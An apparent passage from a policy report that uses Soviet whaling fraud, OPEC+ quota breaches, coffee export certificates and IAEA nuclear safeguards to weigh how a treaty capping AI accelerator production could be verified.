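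*The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (Berzin, 2008) is the posthumous memoir of a whale biologist who condemned the illegal hunting in his secret reports. He also worked as a whaling expert for the regional censor and did his best to make sure that nothing confidential got out.

In November 1993, two years after the Soviet Union dissolved, Alexei Yablokov, science adviser to Russian president Boris Yeltsin, revealed the illegal whaling to a conference of marine mammal scientists in Texas. Former Soviet biologists then helped correct the figures. One of them, Dmitry Tormosov, had kept more than 57,000 whale passports from the Yuri Dolgorukiy fleet, although the rules required them to be destroyed. He had hidden them in his basement, according to Phys.org's *Study suggests Japan falsified catch lengths of sperm whales*. Researchers later found many of the inspectors' reports in Russian public archives.

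### How the USSR delayed foreign observers

Norway first proposed putting international observers on whaling ships in 1954, but the International Observer Scheme did not begin until 1972. Soviet scientists had a good idea of how much inspection would reduce the catch. According to a secret report on the 1961–62 season, 60 percent of the whales that Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken in violation of the rules, and the fleets would lose that share of the catch if international inspection began.

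The USSR delayed the observer plan but never rejected it outright. It first declined to discuss observers while Norway and the Netherlands were outside the convention. After they returned, it wanted to wait until all five governments had ratified their agreement on catch shares. The Soviet commissioner said only observers from communist countries could board Soviet ships. The IWC agreed draft rules in 1963, but the USSR then asked for a larger share of the catch before it would apply them, and the agreement expired unused in 1966. During these talks, in the 1964–65 season, Soviet fleets in the Antarctic killed 1,018 blue, 4,489 humpback and 350 right whales, all of them protected.

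The USSR was only partly to blame for the delay. Norway and the Netherlands had left the convention in a dispute over quotas, the IWC's procedure for changing its rules was slow, and Japan often helped the USSR put off a decision.

### What sperm whale lengths reveal about Japan

Japan may have had its own reasons for avoiding observers. Tormosov's records give the true lengths of sperm whales from waters where Japanese fleets also hunted, so they can be used to test Japanese catch reports. In *Stretching the truth*, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016) compared these lengths with those Japan had reported for the Southern Hemisphere. They concentrated on females, which seldom reach the pre-1972 legal minimum of 11.6 metres.

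| Females of at least 11.6 metres | 1960–71 | From 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese fleets, as reported | 5,686 of 5,799 (98.1%) | 152 of 1,665 (9.1%) |
| Yuri Dolgorukiy fleet, true records | 153 of 5,536 (2.8%) | 171 of 4,153 (4.1%) |

Before 1972, Japan reported 37 times as many female whales of legal length as the Soviet fleet actually caught. It reported that 88.5 percent of its females measured between 11.6 and 12.0 metres, which no natural population would produce. Gujarat's auditors similarly invented pollution readings that clustered just inside the limit. Japan also reported that 99.6 percent of its males were of legal length, although the groups that live in warmer waters include many small young males.

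Geography does not explain the difference, since both countries caught nearly all their females north of 50 degrees south. Soviet crews also did not pass over large females, since those whales would have helped them meet their targets. However, the comparison relies on a single Soviet fleet and does not adjust for how many boats each side used or how long they hunted. Ivashchenko and Clapham made that adjustment in an earlier study of the North Pacific, which the Alaska Fisheries Science Center summarises. There, Japan reported that 1,525 of the 1,568 females it killed in 1968 and 1969 were of legal length, compared with 824 of 12,578 in the true Soviet records. After the adjustment, Japan's claimed catch of legal-sized females was still up to nine times the Soviet catch. In August 1969, when both countries were hunting in the same area, it was more than 30 times that of one of the Soviet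 fleets.

This is strong evidence that the Japanese lengths were false. It is much harder to say whether observers stopped the falsification. Clapham and Ivashchenko treat the fall from 98.1 to 9.1 percent as further evidence of earlier cheating, since the observers arrived in 1972. But the IWC also lowered the minimum length to 9.2 metres that year. Japanese crews could then lawfully catch most of the females whose lengths they would previously have had to exaggerate, so the reports might have become more accurate even without observers.

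It's also impossible to tell from the lengths who falsified them, or whether Japan's government knew. Kasuya (1999), in *Examination of the reliability of catch statistics*, found that the records of Japan's coastal sperm whaling were also unreliable, to a degree that seemed to vary by month, year and company. That variation looks more like the work of individual firms than of a central plan. Ivashchenko and colleagues likewise knew of no evidence that top Japanese officials had planned the deception, as top Soviet officials had planned theirs. Japan's inspectors may have been captured by the industry or deceived by the whalers.

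### Observers from a country that bought the meat

The Soviet fleets killed protected whales even in the observer scheme's first season. *New data on Soviet catches of blue (Balaenoptera musculus) and right whales* documents that they killed 17 blue whales between July and September 1972, some less than 100 nautical miles from the coast of Oregon and Washington. The IWC had protected blue whales throughout the North Pacific since 1966. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes how crews could hide such a catch. The catcher boat radioed ahead, and the factory ship's crew kept the observer off the deck for the half hour or so it took to cut up the whale. Ivashchenko and colleagues report that officers sometimes invited observers to a cabin for food and plenty of vodka.

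The Sovetskaya Ukraina fleet falsified its minke whale catch too, according to a paper that the former Soviet whale biologist Yuri Mikhalev and two co-authors gave the IWC in 2009. The ministry's production plan still required more than the fleet could produce within its catch quota, so the crew would kill three minke whales and record them as two larger ones. They called the unrecorded whales "green whales".

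Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to place observers on each other's whaling ships, and some of these observers apparently knew about the whales caught over quota. The Japanese observers came from their country's whaling industry, and Japan was buying whale meat from the Soviet fleets at sea. Mikhalev's paper suggests that some of the Japanese observers therefore had an interest in overlooking the extra whales. In *Implications of SC/61/IA 20*, Brownell, Ivashchenko and colleagues told the IWC that inspectors should not come from countries with a stake in the whaling they inspect, and advised against reviving the scheme.

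The evidence for this collusion is weaker than that about the Soviet inspectors. It rests largely on one fleet's data and on what former Soviet biologists remember, and nobody knows how many whales the collusion concealed. The observer swap also gave each country a way to retaliate, since a Japanese observer who reported a Soviet ship might expect Soviet observers to be less forgiving on Japanese ships. Kofman and Lawarree's scheme for setting two supervisors against each other fails in this situation, where the supervisors can talk and will meet again.

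Even these observers may have been much better than none. The USSR's large-scale illegal catches stopped when the scheme began, and 17 blue whales is far fewer than the thousand or so that Soviet fleets had killed in a single Antarctic season eight years earlier, though some of that fall must be due to the shortage of whales.

Norwegians had also sailed on the Soviet factory ship Slava much earlier, during its first two Antarctic seasons. Ivashchenko and colleagues believe their presence is why the ship's illegal catches began only in the third season. But the convention did not take effect until November 1948, after the first two seasons had ended, so the timing may be a coincidence.

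The whaling record suggests that a foreign inspector helps only if the inspector's own state does not gain from silence. Japan did gain, because it bought Soviet whale meat and had something to hide about its own whaling. A government that buys accelerators from the fab it inspects might also be tempted to stay silent. Even a state with no such interest may keep quiet. Norway's whalers lost out when the USSR exceeded its quota, but Norway did not speak up at the IWC because it wanted to keep the USSR in the convention.

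## Governments that break their own commodity quotas

Unlike the Soviet Union, which hid its illegal whaling for 45 years, oil exporters exceed their output quotas more or less openly. Outside firms estimate every exporter's production each month, and ministers sometimes admit a breach. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) was founded in 1960 and has assigned quotas since 1982. Since 2016 it has coordinated them with Russia, Kazakhstan and other exporters through a larger group, OPEC+, which had 21 members in late 2026. OPEC+ has fairly good information about overproduction but no penalty for it, so its record gives some idea of how far measurement alone can limit overproduction.

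### How OPEC+ sets quotas and counts barrels

OPEC+ ministers set each country's quota by taking a baseline, roughly what the country could produce, and subtracting its share of whatever cut the group has agreed. A smaller group, seven countries by mid-2026, coordinates further voluntary changes. Decisions need consensus, so each government can in effect veto its own quota.

OPEC members have good reason to doubt each other's reported output. As Mollet and Al Muhanna (2018) explain in *OPEC Oil Production Data*, a member gains by overstating its output when it wants a bigger quota and by understating it when it is overproducing. Many members send OPEC no figures. The OPEC secretariat therefore judges compliance by the average of estimates from "secondary sources", a group of outside agencies and consultancies.

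These analysts work backwards from exports, since tankers carry away most of the oil:

output = exports + domestic use + increase in stocks.

If tankers load 1.5 million barrels a day, refineries take 300,000 and storage tanks gain 50,000, the wells must have produced 1.85 million. Cargoes are fairly easy to count, although some tankers switch off the transponders that show where they are. Domestic use and stocks are harder to measure. Mollet and Al Muhanna found that analysts' estimates of OPEC's total output in 2016 differed by as much as 1.5 million barrels a day, or nearly 5 percent. The analysts also consult one another, so close agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Even so, their estimates are probably better than the official ones. Iraq's oil ministry, for example, reported almost exactly 4.36 million barrels a day, month after month, from September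 2017.

The members choose the secondary sources together. In March 2022 they dropped the International Energy Agency, which represents oil-consuming countries and had been lobbying for more supply, S&P Global reported. In February 2025 they replaced the US Energy Information Administration and the consultancy Rystad Energy with three other firms, according to the trade weekly MEES. No single government picks or pays the sources that estimate its output, whereas the factories in Gujarat picked and paid their own auditors. But the members can jointly remove a source they dislike.

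OPEC+ usually reports compliance as the actual cut divided by the promised cut. For the whole group, this figure reached 320 percent in June 2022, when members produced 2.84 million barrels a day less than their combined target, according to Argus' *Opec+ compliance surges to 320pc in June* (2022). These figures imply a promised cut of about 1.3 million barrels a day and an actual cut of more than 4 million. Much of the shortfall came from countries unable to pump their quotas. A group total can therefore hide a member's overproduction, just as idle fabs in one country could offset and hide extra accelerators made in another.

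### How often members exceed their quotas

Jeff Colgan (2014), in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, compared OPEC's quotas with American estimates of its members' monthly production from 1982 to 2009. The members as a group exceeded their quotas in 96 percent of months. On average, the nine main members produced 10 percent more than their quotas allowed, an excess of 1.8 million barrels a day, which is more than Libya's entire output in 2009. When a member did stay within its quota, the cause was often a strike or an accident.

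Algeria exceeded its quota in every month and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 96 percent of months, compared with 82 percent for Saudi Arabia, the largest producer. Small producers have a stronger commercial motive to overproduce, but these figures fit that explanation only loosely, since Iran and Venezuela exceeded their quotas less often than Saudi Arabia.

Colgan also asked whether the quotas affected production at all. Changes in quotas explained at most 1.8 percent of the month-to-month variation in the main members' output. Countries that joined OPEC increased production about as fast in the five years after joining as in the five years before. Among 42 oil-producing countries, OPEC members used up their reserves more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once he allowed for reserves per head, investment risk and several other factors. He concluded that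 OPEC rarely if ever constrains its members.

The economist James Smith, whose work Colgan cites, found more restraint. He put average overproduction at only 4 percent, apparently using the same data for a different period. He judged OPEC to be less than a perfect cartel but much more than a set of rivals acting alone. A 4 percent overrun is also within the range by which the secondary sources disagreed in 2016.

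Michael Levi, an energy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, questioned Colgan's method. A government that chooses to hold back production has less need to attract investors, so a poor investment climate could partly result from OPEC membership. Controlling for investment risk would then remove some of the effect Colgan was looking for. Levi also objected to treating a statistically insignificant effect as little or no effect. In Colgan's own figures, members other than Saudi Arabia produced 6.6 percent less than his model predicted. Colgan replies in the paper that even if they held this oil back deliberately, it came to only about 2 percent of the world market in 2009.

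OPEC+ has complied closely with its quotas at least once. After the pandemic cut demand for oil in 2020, its members agreed to reduce output by 9.7 million barrels a day, later eased to 7.7 million. S&P Global (2020) reported collective compliance of 101 percent that August, when extra oil would have been especially damaging to prices. This looks like an exception, because Dibooglu and AlGudhea found in *All Time Cheaters Versus Cheaters in Distress* that most members overproduce in the medium to long run whether real oil prices are rising or falling.

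### Kazakhstan's unpaid barrels

The only formal remedy for overproduction in OPEC+ is "compensation", in which a member promises to produce below its quota by the same amount in later months. The member owes nothing beyond the original excess and can reschedule the cuts. Argus' *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025) reports that six countries published plans in September 2025 that put off most of their compensation until 2026. Together they had exceeded their targets by an average of 252,000 barrels a day since January 2024.

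Kazakhstan has the most overproduction to make up for. In January 2025 the consortium that runs its Tengiz field, led by the American company Chevron, started a new production unit about six months earlier than the government had expected. Argus, a price-reporting agency, estimated that the country produced a record 1.75 million barrels a day in February, 280,000 above its target. Deputy energy minister Alibek Zhamauov said, "We fully understand we are overproducing." The ministry asked the foreign operators for sharp cuts and aimed to reduce output to 1.45 million barrels a day in March.

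Output barely fell over the year. In *Brake or stimulus*, Lysenko puts average production in 2025 at about 1.74 million barrels a day, 15 percent over the average quota of 1.51 million. A fab with a quota of 100,000 accelerators would exceed it by the same proportion if it made 115,000. OPEC's statistics give a slightly higher output of 1.78 million barrels a day. At $70 a barrel, the extra 230,000 barrels a day in Lysenko's figures would have been worth nearly $6 billion over the year.

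The promised repayments then grew too large to be believable. In December 2025 Kazakhstan promised to produce 12.7 million tons less than its quotas over the first half of 2026, or a little over 500,000 barrels a day. A plan reported by Trend (2026) in April raised the cut to 879,000 barrels a day for June and July. Kazakhstan's quota for June was 1.599 million, so it would have had to cut production to 720,000, about two-fifths of the 2025 level. The cut was equivalent to closing Tengiz, the country's largest field, which had produced 878,000 barrels a day in February 2025.

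On 10 June 2026 Kazakhstan's energy minister, Yerlan Akkenzhenov, said the country was "acting specifically in its own national interest", according to Interfax's *Kazakhstan to prioritize national interests in compliance with OPEC+ deal* (2026). War with Iran had restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and he said Kazakhstan's customers were asking for more oil. He repeated this position in November.

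Kazakhstan exceeds its quota partly because it is unable to cut output enough. International consortia run its three giant fields, Tengiz, Kashagan and Karachaganak, which together produced over 60 percent of its oil in 2024. Lysenko says the government has limited influence over them. The other fields together produce less than 700,000 barrels a day. Offsetting the 2025 overrun from those fields alone would have meant cutting their output by about a third, and much of their oil goes to Kazakhstan's own refineries.

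But the government also wanted the oil. It taxes the consortia, and its national oil company owns 20 percent of Tengiz. In April 2025, soon after the ministry had promised cuts, Akkenzhenov said that if other members were dissatisfied with Kazakhstan's adjustments, it would again act in its national interest. A year later he told a government meeting that officials were negotiating with the major operators about increasing production, according to The Astana Times' *UAE Exit Puts OPEC+ and Kazakhstan's Oil Strategy to Test* (2026). Output of oil and condensate in the first quarter of 2026 was about a fifth lower than a year earlier, but Tengiz was still recovering from a disruption, so the drop is weak evidence of compliance. The breach in early 2025 probably happened largely because the government was unable to cut output, but it later stopped trying to correct the breach because it was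 unwilling to.

A host state with a foreign-owned fab, such as TSMC's plant in Arizona, could also excuse overproduction by saying it has no power to order cuts. A chip treaty could remove this excuse by requiring every host to secure that power in the fab's licence before the fab opens.

Other members have known about Kazakhstan's overproduction throughout, but the country has suffered few consequences. In the condition for tolerating a breach, G > D × S, the chance of detection D was close to 1 while the penalty S was close to zero. The only real deterrent Lysenko identifies is that other members might overproduce too and drive down the price. Saudi Arabia and Russia are unwilling to start a price collapse over a country with about 2 percent of world production. The oil analyst Askar Ismailov told The Astana Times that the main risk for Kazakhstan was a weaker position when it next asked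 for flexibility on its quota.

### Disputed baselines and departing members

Iraq is challenging the way OPEC+ calculates its quota. Until now members have mostly bargained over their baselines, but in November 2025 they agreed to base quotas for 2027 onwards on an outside assessment of how much each could produce. Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) defines this capacity as the average daily output that a country can reach within 90 days and sustain for a year, including planned maintenance. The American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton was to assess most members. Russia and Venezuela would have a different assessor because of sanctions, and Iran's figure would be based on its recent production.

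The preliminary assessment put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq called this too low, and its deputy prime minister for energy said he was seeking a quota of 5.9 million. Kazakhstan also disputed its figure. On 29 November 2026, ministers postponed the decision until June 2027, or earlier if market conditions allow (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, 2026). The next day, Iraqi officials were considering suspending the country's OPEC membership or leaving altogether, according to *Iraq seen to consider suspending Opec membership amid capacity clash* (Gulf Times, 2026).

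A member's threat to leave is credible because others have left. Angola quit OPEC in 2024 after a dispute over its quota, and the UAE left OPEC+ on 1 May 2026 after years of asking for a higher one. A compensation plan published weeks earlier had required the UAE to cut production by 178,000 barrels a day in March. Any cuts it still owed on 1 May presumably lapsed when it left. The other members can hardly press an overproducer that can cancel its obligations by leaving. The whaling countries kept quiet about Soviet catches out of a similar fear.

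Seven of the remaining countries had a combined quota of about 31.01 million barrels a day for December 2026, including 4.43 million for Iraq, according to Xinhua's *OPEC+ to maintain oil output for 3rd consecutive month in December* (2026). Kazakhstan's quota was 1.628 million. Delegates told Astakhova and colleagues that the existing targets would continue through March 2027, but the group's statement listed no quotas for the new year. One analyst quoted in Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026) expected OPEC+ to enter 2027 producing over 2 million barrels a day less than its quotas allow. That shortfall would be poor evidence of discipline, because wars are disrupting exports from the Gulf and Russia.

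An independent assessment makes it harder for a country to win a larger quota by exaggerating its capacity, but it also gives the country a reason to build more capacity. Saudi Arabia's energy minister welcomed this, saying the process rewards investment in production. In a chip agreement, this incentive would be a serious flaw, because the production cap in the MIRI draft treaty is meant to limit new capacity.

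### Texas and the federal ban on hot oil

Colgan notes that OPEC's founders modelled it on the Texas Railroad Commission, which limited the state's oil production. In the early 1930s the Commission had trouble enforcing its limits too. Prospectors discovered the huge East Texas field in October 1930, and so many small producers drilled there that oil sold for as little as ten cents a barrel the following summer. The Commission set limits for the wells, and in August 1931 the governor sent the National Guard to shut the field down, but federal judges struck down several of the orders. Producers pumped above their limits through hidden pipes and bribed some of the inspectors. Refiners bought this "hot oil" cheaply and shipped the petrol to other states.

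Texas had little control over the oil once it left the state, but the federal government could regulate trade between states. In 1933 Congress authorised the president to ban interstate shipments of hot oil. The Supreme Court struck that provision down in January 1935 because Congress had set no standard for using the power. The following month Congress passed the Connally Act, which imposed the ban directly. The Act let the government require a certificate showing that oil from a particular area was within the state's limits. Anyone who knowingly shipped hot oil across a state line risked a fine of up to $2,000 and six months in prison, and the government could confiscate the oil.

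The trade in hot oil largely ended, but Texas had also tightened its supervision of refineries by then, so the federal law may not have been the only cause. The state's leaders also wanted the law, which helped. Its sponsor, Tom Connally, was a senator from Texas, and the federal certificates enforced limits that the state itself had set. Texas had been failing to enforce those limits mainly because it lacked the capacity. A complicit host state would oppose outside help, and there is no legislature above it that could impose a similar law.

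### Coffee importers who checked certificates

The International Coffee Agreement gave importing countries much of the job of checking export quotas. Exporting countries that joined the first agreement, in 1962, accepted quotas to support prices. The United States and most other large importers also joined and agreed to help enforce them. Each lawful shipment needed a certificate of origin, which customs officers in the importing country collected. The International Coffee Organization in London used the certificates to total each country's exports. Later the certificates also needed stamps, and each exporting country received only enough to cover its quota. Extra coffee then had no lawful way into the largest markets, even if the exporting government was willing to let it leave port.

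Importers paid more for coffee as a result. The US government accepted the higher prices largely because, after the Cuban revolution, it feared that low prices would push other Latin American countries towards communism.

The scheme's weak point was trade with countries outside it. Exporters could sell as much as they liked to non-members, including much of the Soviet bloc, and sometimes charged them about half the price that members paid. Traders then smuggled some of this coffee into member countries with false papers. The industry called the smuggled coffee "tourist coffee". American resentment of the discounts contributed to the breakdown of the quotas in July 1989. Coffee prices fell by about half within months, which suggests the quotas had kept a good deal of coffee off the market despite the smuggling.

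### What chip buyers could enforce

Importing countries could copy the coffee scheme by admitting only accelerators with a certificate showing they fall within the host's quota. The scheme suits chips better than coffee, because a manufacturer can give every accelerator its own serial number and a few large companies buy most of them. Certificates would be harder to forge if the importers, rather than the host state, issued them in numbers matching the quota.

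Whether importers would do this depends on what they want from the quota. Oil quotas are meant to keep prices high, so a country that buys oil gains when an exporter breaks one. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the United States had pressed Iraq and Venezuela to leave OPEC. A chip quota would be meant to improve safety, with high prices as a side effect, so governments that took the danger seriously would have their own reason to refuse cheap extra chips. The coffee agreement suggests that buyers can put such a reason ahead of price for decades, and that enforcement weakens when they stop caring about it.

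Because the aims differ, chip-producing countries also can't use the oil exporters' main threat. Saudi Arabia can punish overproducers by pumping more oil itself, which lowers the price they receive. A chip-producing country that retaliated by exceeding its own quota would add to the danger the agreement was supposed to reduce.

Compensation would also work less well for chips. Consumers burn most oil soon after it is extracted, so a later production cut can make up for an earlier excess, but AI chips stay in use for years. If a fab makes 15,000 too many in one quarter and 15,000 too few in the next, AI developers have had only a few months' use of the extra chips. If the host keeps postponing the cut, as Kazakhstan did, developers may have had years of use, and no later cut can undo the training they did in that time.

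Border checks also miss chips that never reach a participating importer. Coffee sold to a non-member harmed the agreement mainly when traders brought it back into a member country, but an accelerator adds to the danger wherever it runs, and developers elsewhere can rent it over the internet. Accelerators that China made for its own AI developers would never cross a border. The Connally Act had a similar gap, because it left Texas to regulate oil that stayed in the state.

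## How nuclear inspectors use and check national accounts

Nuclear inspectors can enter a plant, read its records and weigh the material there, unlike analysts who estimate oil output from outside. Their checks, called safeguards, are meant to show that states are not turning civil nuclear material into weapons. Safeguards are the largest working example of national inspection audited by an outside body. In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applied them in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In most of these states, a national authority draws up the accounts of nuclear material and IAEA inspectors test them.

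### What the rules require of the state and the IAEA

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promise not to acquire them and must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The IAEA set out the standard terms in INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 7 requires each country to maintain a state system of accounting and control (SSAC), which records the country's nuclear material and reports it to the IAEA. The IAEA must verify the system's findings, partly through "independent measurements and observations". Paragraph 31 requires the IAEA to "make full use" of the national system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

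Inspectors' duties to use the national accounts and to check them independently conflict to some extent, because an independent measurement usually repeats one that somebody in the country has already made. In practice, inspectors use the accounts to find out what should be where, then re-measure enough of it to judge whether the accounts are right.

The IAEA's mid-1970s article *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material* describes the separate roles of national systems and the agency. Experts who met in Tokyo in 1973 concluded that a national system guards against diversion, meaning the removal of material to unauthorised uses, by "operators, individuals or groups within its jurisdiction", a list that does not include the government itself. The IAEA alone is responsible for detecting diversion from the activities under its safeguards, whoever is behind it, and cannot transfer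 that responsibility to the state.

How much the IAEA inspects depends partly on how good the national system is. According to the same article, most national authorities only checked that operators could account for their material. A few continuously verified the accounts themselves, much as the IAEA does. In those countries, the IAEA's governing board was willing to let inspectors check the stock less often and to accept that a somewhat larger loss might go undetected. If the national checks fell short, the IAEA could increase its own. But nobody had quantified how much the IAEA's conclusions would improve if national checks were stricter.

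The IAEA judges a national system by how promptly it reports, how well its figures match the inspectors' measurements, and how much material it can't account for. Paragraph 81 of INFCIRC/153 adds whether the system is independent of the plant operators, which matters most where the state runs the plants itself. The other criteria mainly test competence, so a competent government that intends to cheat could meet them and receive fewer inspections as a result.

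### How inspectors check the accounts

Operators divide a nuclear plant into material balance areas, zones small enough that they can measure all the nuclear material that enters or leaves. They record each movement in a ledger and periodically take a physical inventory by measuring all the material in the area. The national authority should check these records before it sends them to the IAEA. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares the process to financial accounting but warns that the two differ greatly. For instance, an accountant can count money exactly, but every weighing or chemical analysis of plutonium has some error.

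According to IAEA training slides, inspectors audit the plant's ledger and compare it with the state's reports. The comparison exposes a national authority that has altered the operator's figures. Both sets of records could be false and still match, so inspectors also verify the material itself by weighing containers, measuring radiation and taking samples for analysis in the IAEA's own laboratory near Vienna or in one of the 26 others it has approved.

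The IAEA then calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF), which is the difference between the amount that should be in the area and the amount actually measured there:

MUF = (starting inventory + receipts − shipments) − ending inventory.

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships 950. It should have 450 kilograms left, but the operator measures 447, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kilograms. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, an honest plant's MUF would fall within about 4 kilograms of zero 95 percent of the time, so 3 kilograms is no cause for alarm. For comparison, the mid-1970s article puts the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb at up to 8 kilograms. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to state the limits of accuracy alongside the MUF for each area.

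Large plants are much harder to check this way. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 percent, the standard deviation is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount needed for a bomb. The usual remedy is to measure smaller areas or take inventories more often. With a monthly inventory, the plant handles about 667 kilograms between measurements, and a 1 percent error is only 6.7 kilograms. A sudden loss of 8 kilograms would then exceed one standard deviation, though it might still be mistaken for measurement error. The removal of half a kilogram a month would be very hard to detect.

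An operator can also reduce the MUF to zero by falsifying the ending inventory. In the first example, the operator could report 450 kilograms instead of 447. Inspectors guard against this by checking a random sample of the declared material. Suppose the 450 kilograms are declared as 45 cans of 10 kilograms each, and inspectors measure nine cans and find an average of 9.8 kilograms. Across all 45 cans, that average implies a shortfall of 9 kilograms, even though the operator's books balance.

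The number of cans to check depends on how the thief would hide the loss. If there are N cans and d of them are empty, inspectors who can accept a chance β of missing all the empty ones need to check roughly

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d)).

A thief could steal 8 kilograms from a store of 100 two-kilogram cans by emptying four of them. Inspectors would have to check 44 cans to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the empty ones. If they checked only 20, the chance would be about 60 percent. A more careful thief would take a little from every can, in which case inspectors could check fewer cans but would need very precise measurements. Either way, the operator must not know in advance which cans the inspectors will choose. The repeat measurements in Gujarat relied on the same uncertainty.

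Once inspectors have checked a container, they can seal it and point a camera at it. At the next visit they examine the seal and the recording, which is much faster than measuring everything again. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended instruments worked more than 99.9 percent of the time. Some send their data straight to the IAEA's offices. At seven Canadian sites, the IAEA has approved software that helps inspectors review the images. National authorities supply some of the cameras and other hardware for joint use. This saves money, but the IAEA then has to make sure that the state has not tampered with the equipment it supplied.

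### Iraq's correct but incomplete accounts

All these methods start with material the state has declared. They test whether the accounts are correct, meaning that the declared items are as the state describes them. Correct accounts can still be incomplete, because the state may have a plant or stock that it has not declared. A balance for chips would have the same limitation if the fab or its host state concealed a production line.

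Iraq showed how serious this gap was. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found it there, as Iraq had reported. But Iraq was secretly working on enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at other sites. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion.

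The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors far greater rights to search the country. In June they photographed trucks removing large parts of enrichment machines from a military base, and in July Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme. The secret work had developed within the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, which also dealt with the IAEA. Better training for Iraq's nuclear accountants would have made no difference, since their government was running the programme.

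Iraq also planned to misuse the declared fuel. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel and make a bomb before inspectors could stop it, but the war interrupted the work. A correct account therefore shows only that the material was there at the last inspection. How much warning inspectors get depends on how soon they return and how long it takes to turn the material into a weapon.

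The IAEA had always been formally responsible for undeclared material, because INFCIRC/153 applies safeguards to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. But routine inspectors had access mainly to agreed points in declared plants, and in Iraq they had little information that would have led them to look elsewhere.

At the end of 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2. According to the IAEA (2013), its staff proposed measures for finding undeclared material and activities. The agency could use some of these measures under existing agreements but might need new legal authority for others. In 1997 its board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to provide that authority.

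A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must declare much more, including relevant research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of certain equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces there to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. They also use satellite images and trade data to look for undeclared activities.

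If the IAEA becomes confident that a state's declarations are correct and complete, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, according to NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) notes that the IAEA had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with the Additional Protocol in force.

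The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and 47 states with safeguards agreements had not brought it into force by June 2025. For most of those states, the IAEA can at best conclude that the declared material remains in peaceful use. The broader conclusion is a judgement, and the IAEA can withdraw it, as it did for one state in 2019.

### What South Korea failed to report

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a government institute, had secretly enriched uranium four years earlier. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) gives the results of the investigation that followed. In early 2000 the scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium to an average of 10 percent uranium-235, and to 77 percent at the highest. They had produced only 200 milligrams. Inspectors also found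 out about earlier undeclared work:

- From 1979 to 1981, scientists tried a chemical method of enrichment that barely raised the share of uranium-235.
- In 1982 they dissolved irradiated uranium from a research reactor in an experiment to separate plutonium from it.
- During the 1980s they made about 154 kilograms of uranium metal, and later used some of it in the laser experiments.

The amounts were far too small for a material balance to detect. The enriched uranium contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA's 1970s article gives as the upper threshold for a bomb.

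South Korea had also given the IAEA false information about declared material used in the plutonium experiment. Its inventory list of 31 May 1982 placed a small fuel assembly in the reactor, though the scientists had already dissolved it. In 1983 South Korea reported the assembly as waste that had never been irradiated, although it had earlier reported the irradiation. Comparing those reports might have raised questions at the time. The uranium metal was instead a failure of completeness, because South Korea had left it out of the accounts.

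Inspectors first found evidence of the plutonium work in November 1997, when they detected two particles containing plutonium in samples from a hot cell, a shielded chamber for handling radioactive material, at the old reactor site in Seoul. This kind of sampling was fairly new for such places, and the IAEA treated the result with caution. It raised the matter in December 1999, but South Korea did not admit to separating plutonium. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea admitted the experiment in March 2004, more than six years after the first discovery.

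The laser experiments came to light when South Korea had to prepare its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. South Korea had refused IAEA requests to visit KAERI's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. After the protocol took effect in February 2004, inspectors entered the centre in March, but South Korea did not let them take samples and still maintained that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material. Kang, Suzuki and Hayes (2004), in *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, write that KAERI confessed to the science ministry in late June because it feared that samples would expose the experiments. The ministry then had to report them to the IAEA.

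The government said it had not known about or authorised any of this work. It told inspectors that only KAERI's president had approved the laser experiments. Kang and his co-authors largely accept this account. They criticise the ministry for regulating its scientists poorly but argue that neither the government nor senior policymakers supported the enrichment.

A diplomat quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA* (2004) thought higher officials had probably known, because the experiments involved 14 government scientists, expensive equipment and earlier attempts to deceive the IAEA. The number of scientists fits poorly with the official account. In September, Kang and colleagues had reported that only four or five researchers took part, which sounds more like a private experiment.

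The refusals to let inspectors visit in 2002 and 2003 also count against the government, although its officials may have believed what KAERI told them. If they did, the national system failed because it depended on the institute for information, which looks more like capture or incapacity than complicity. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which it was.

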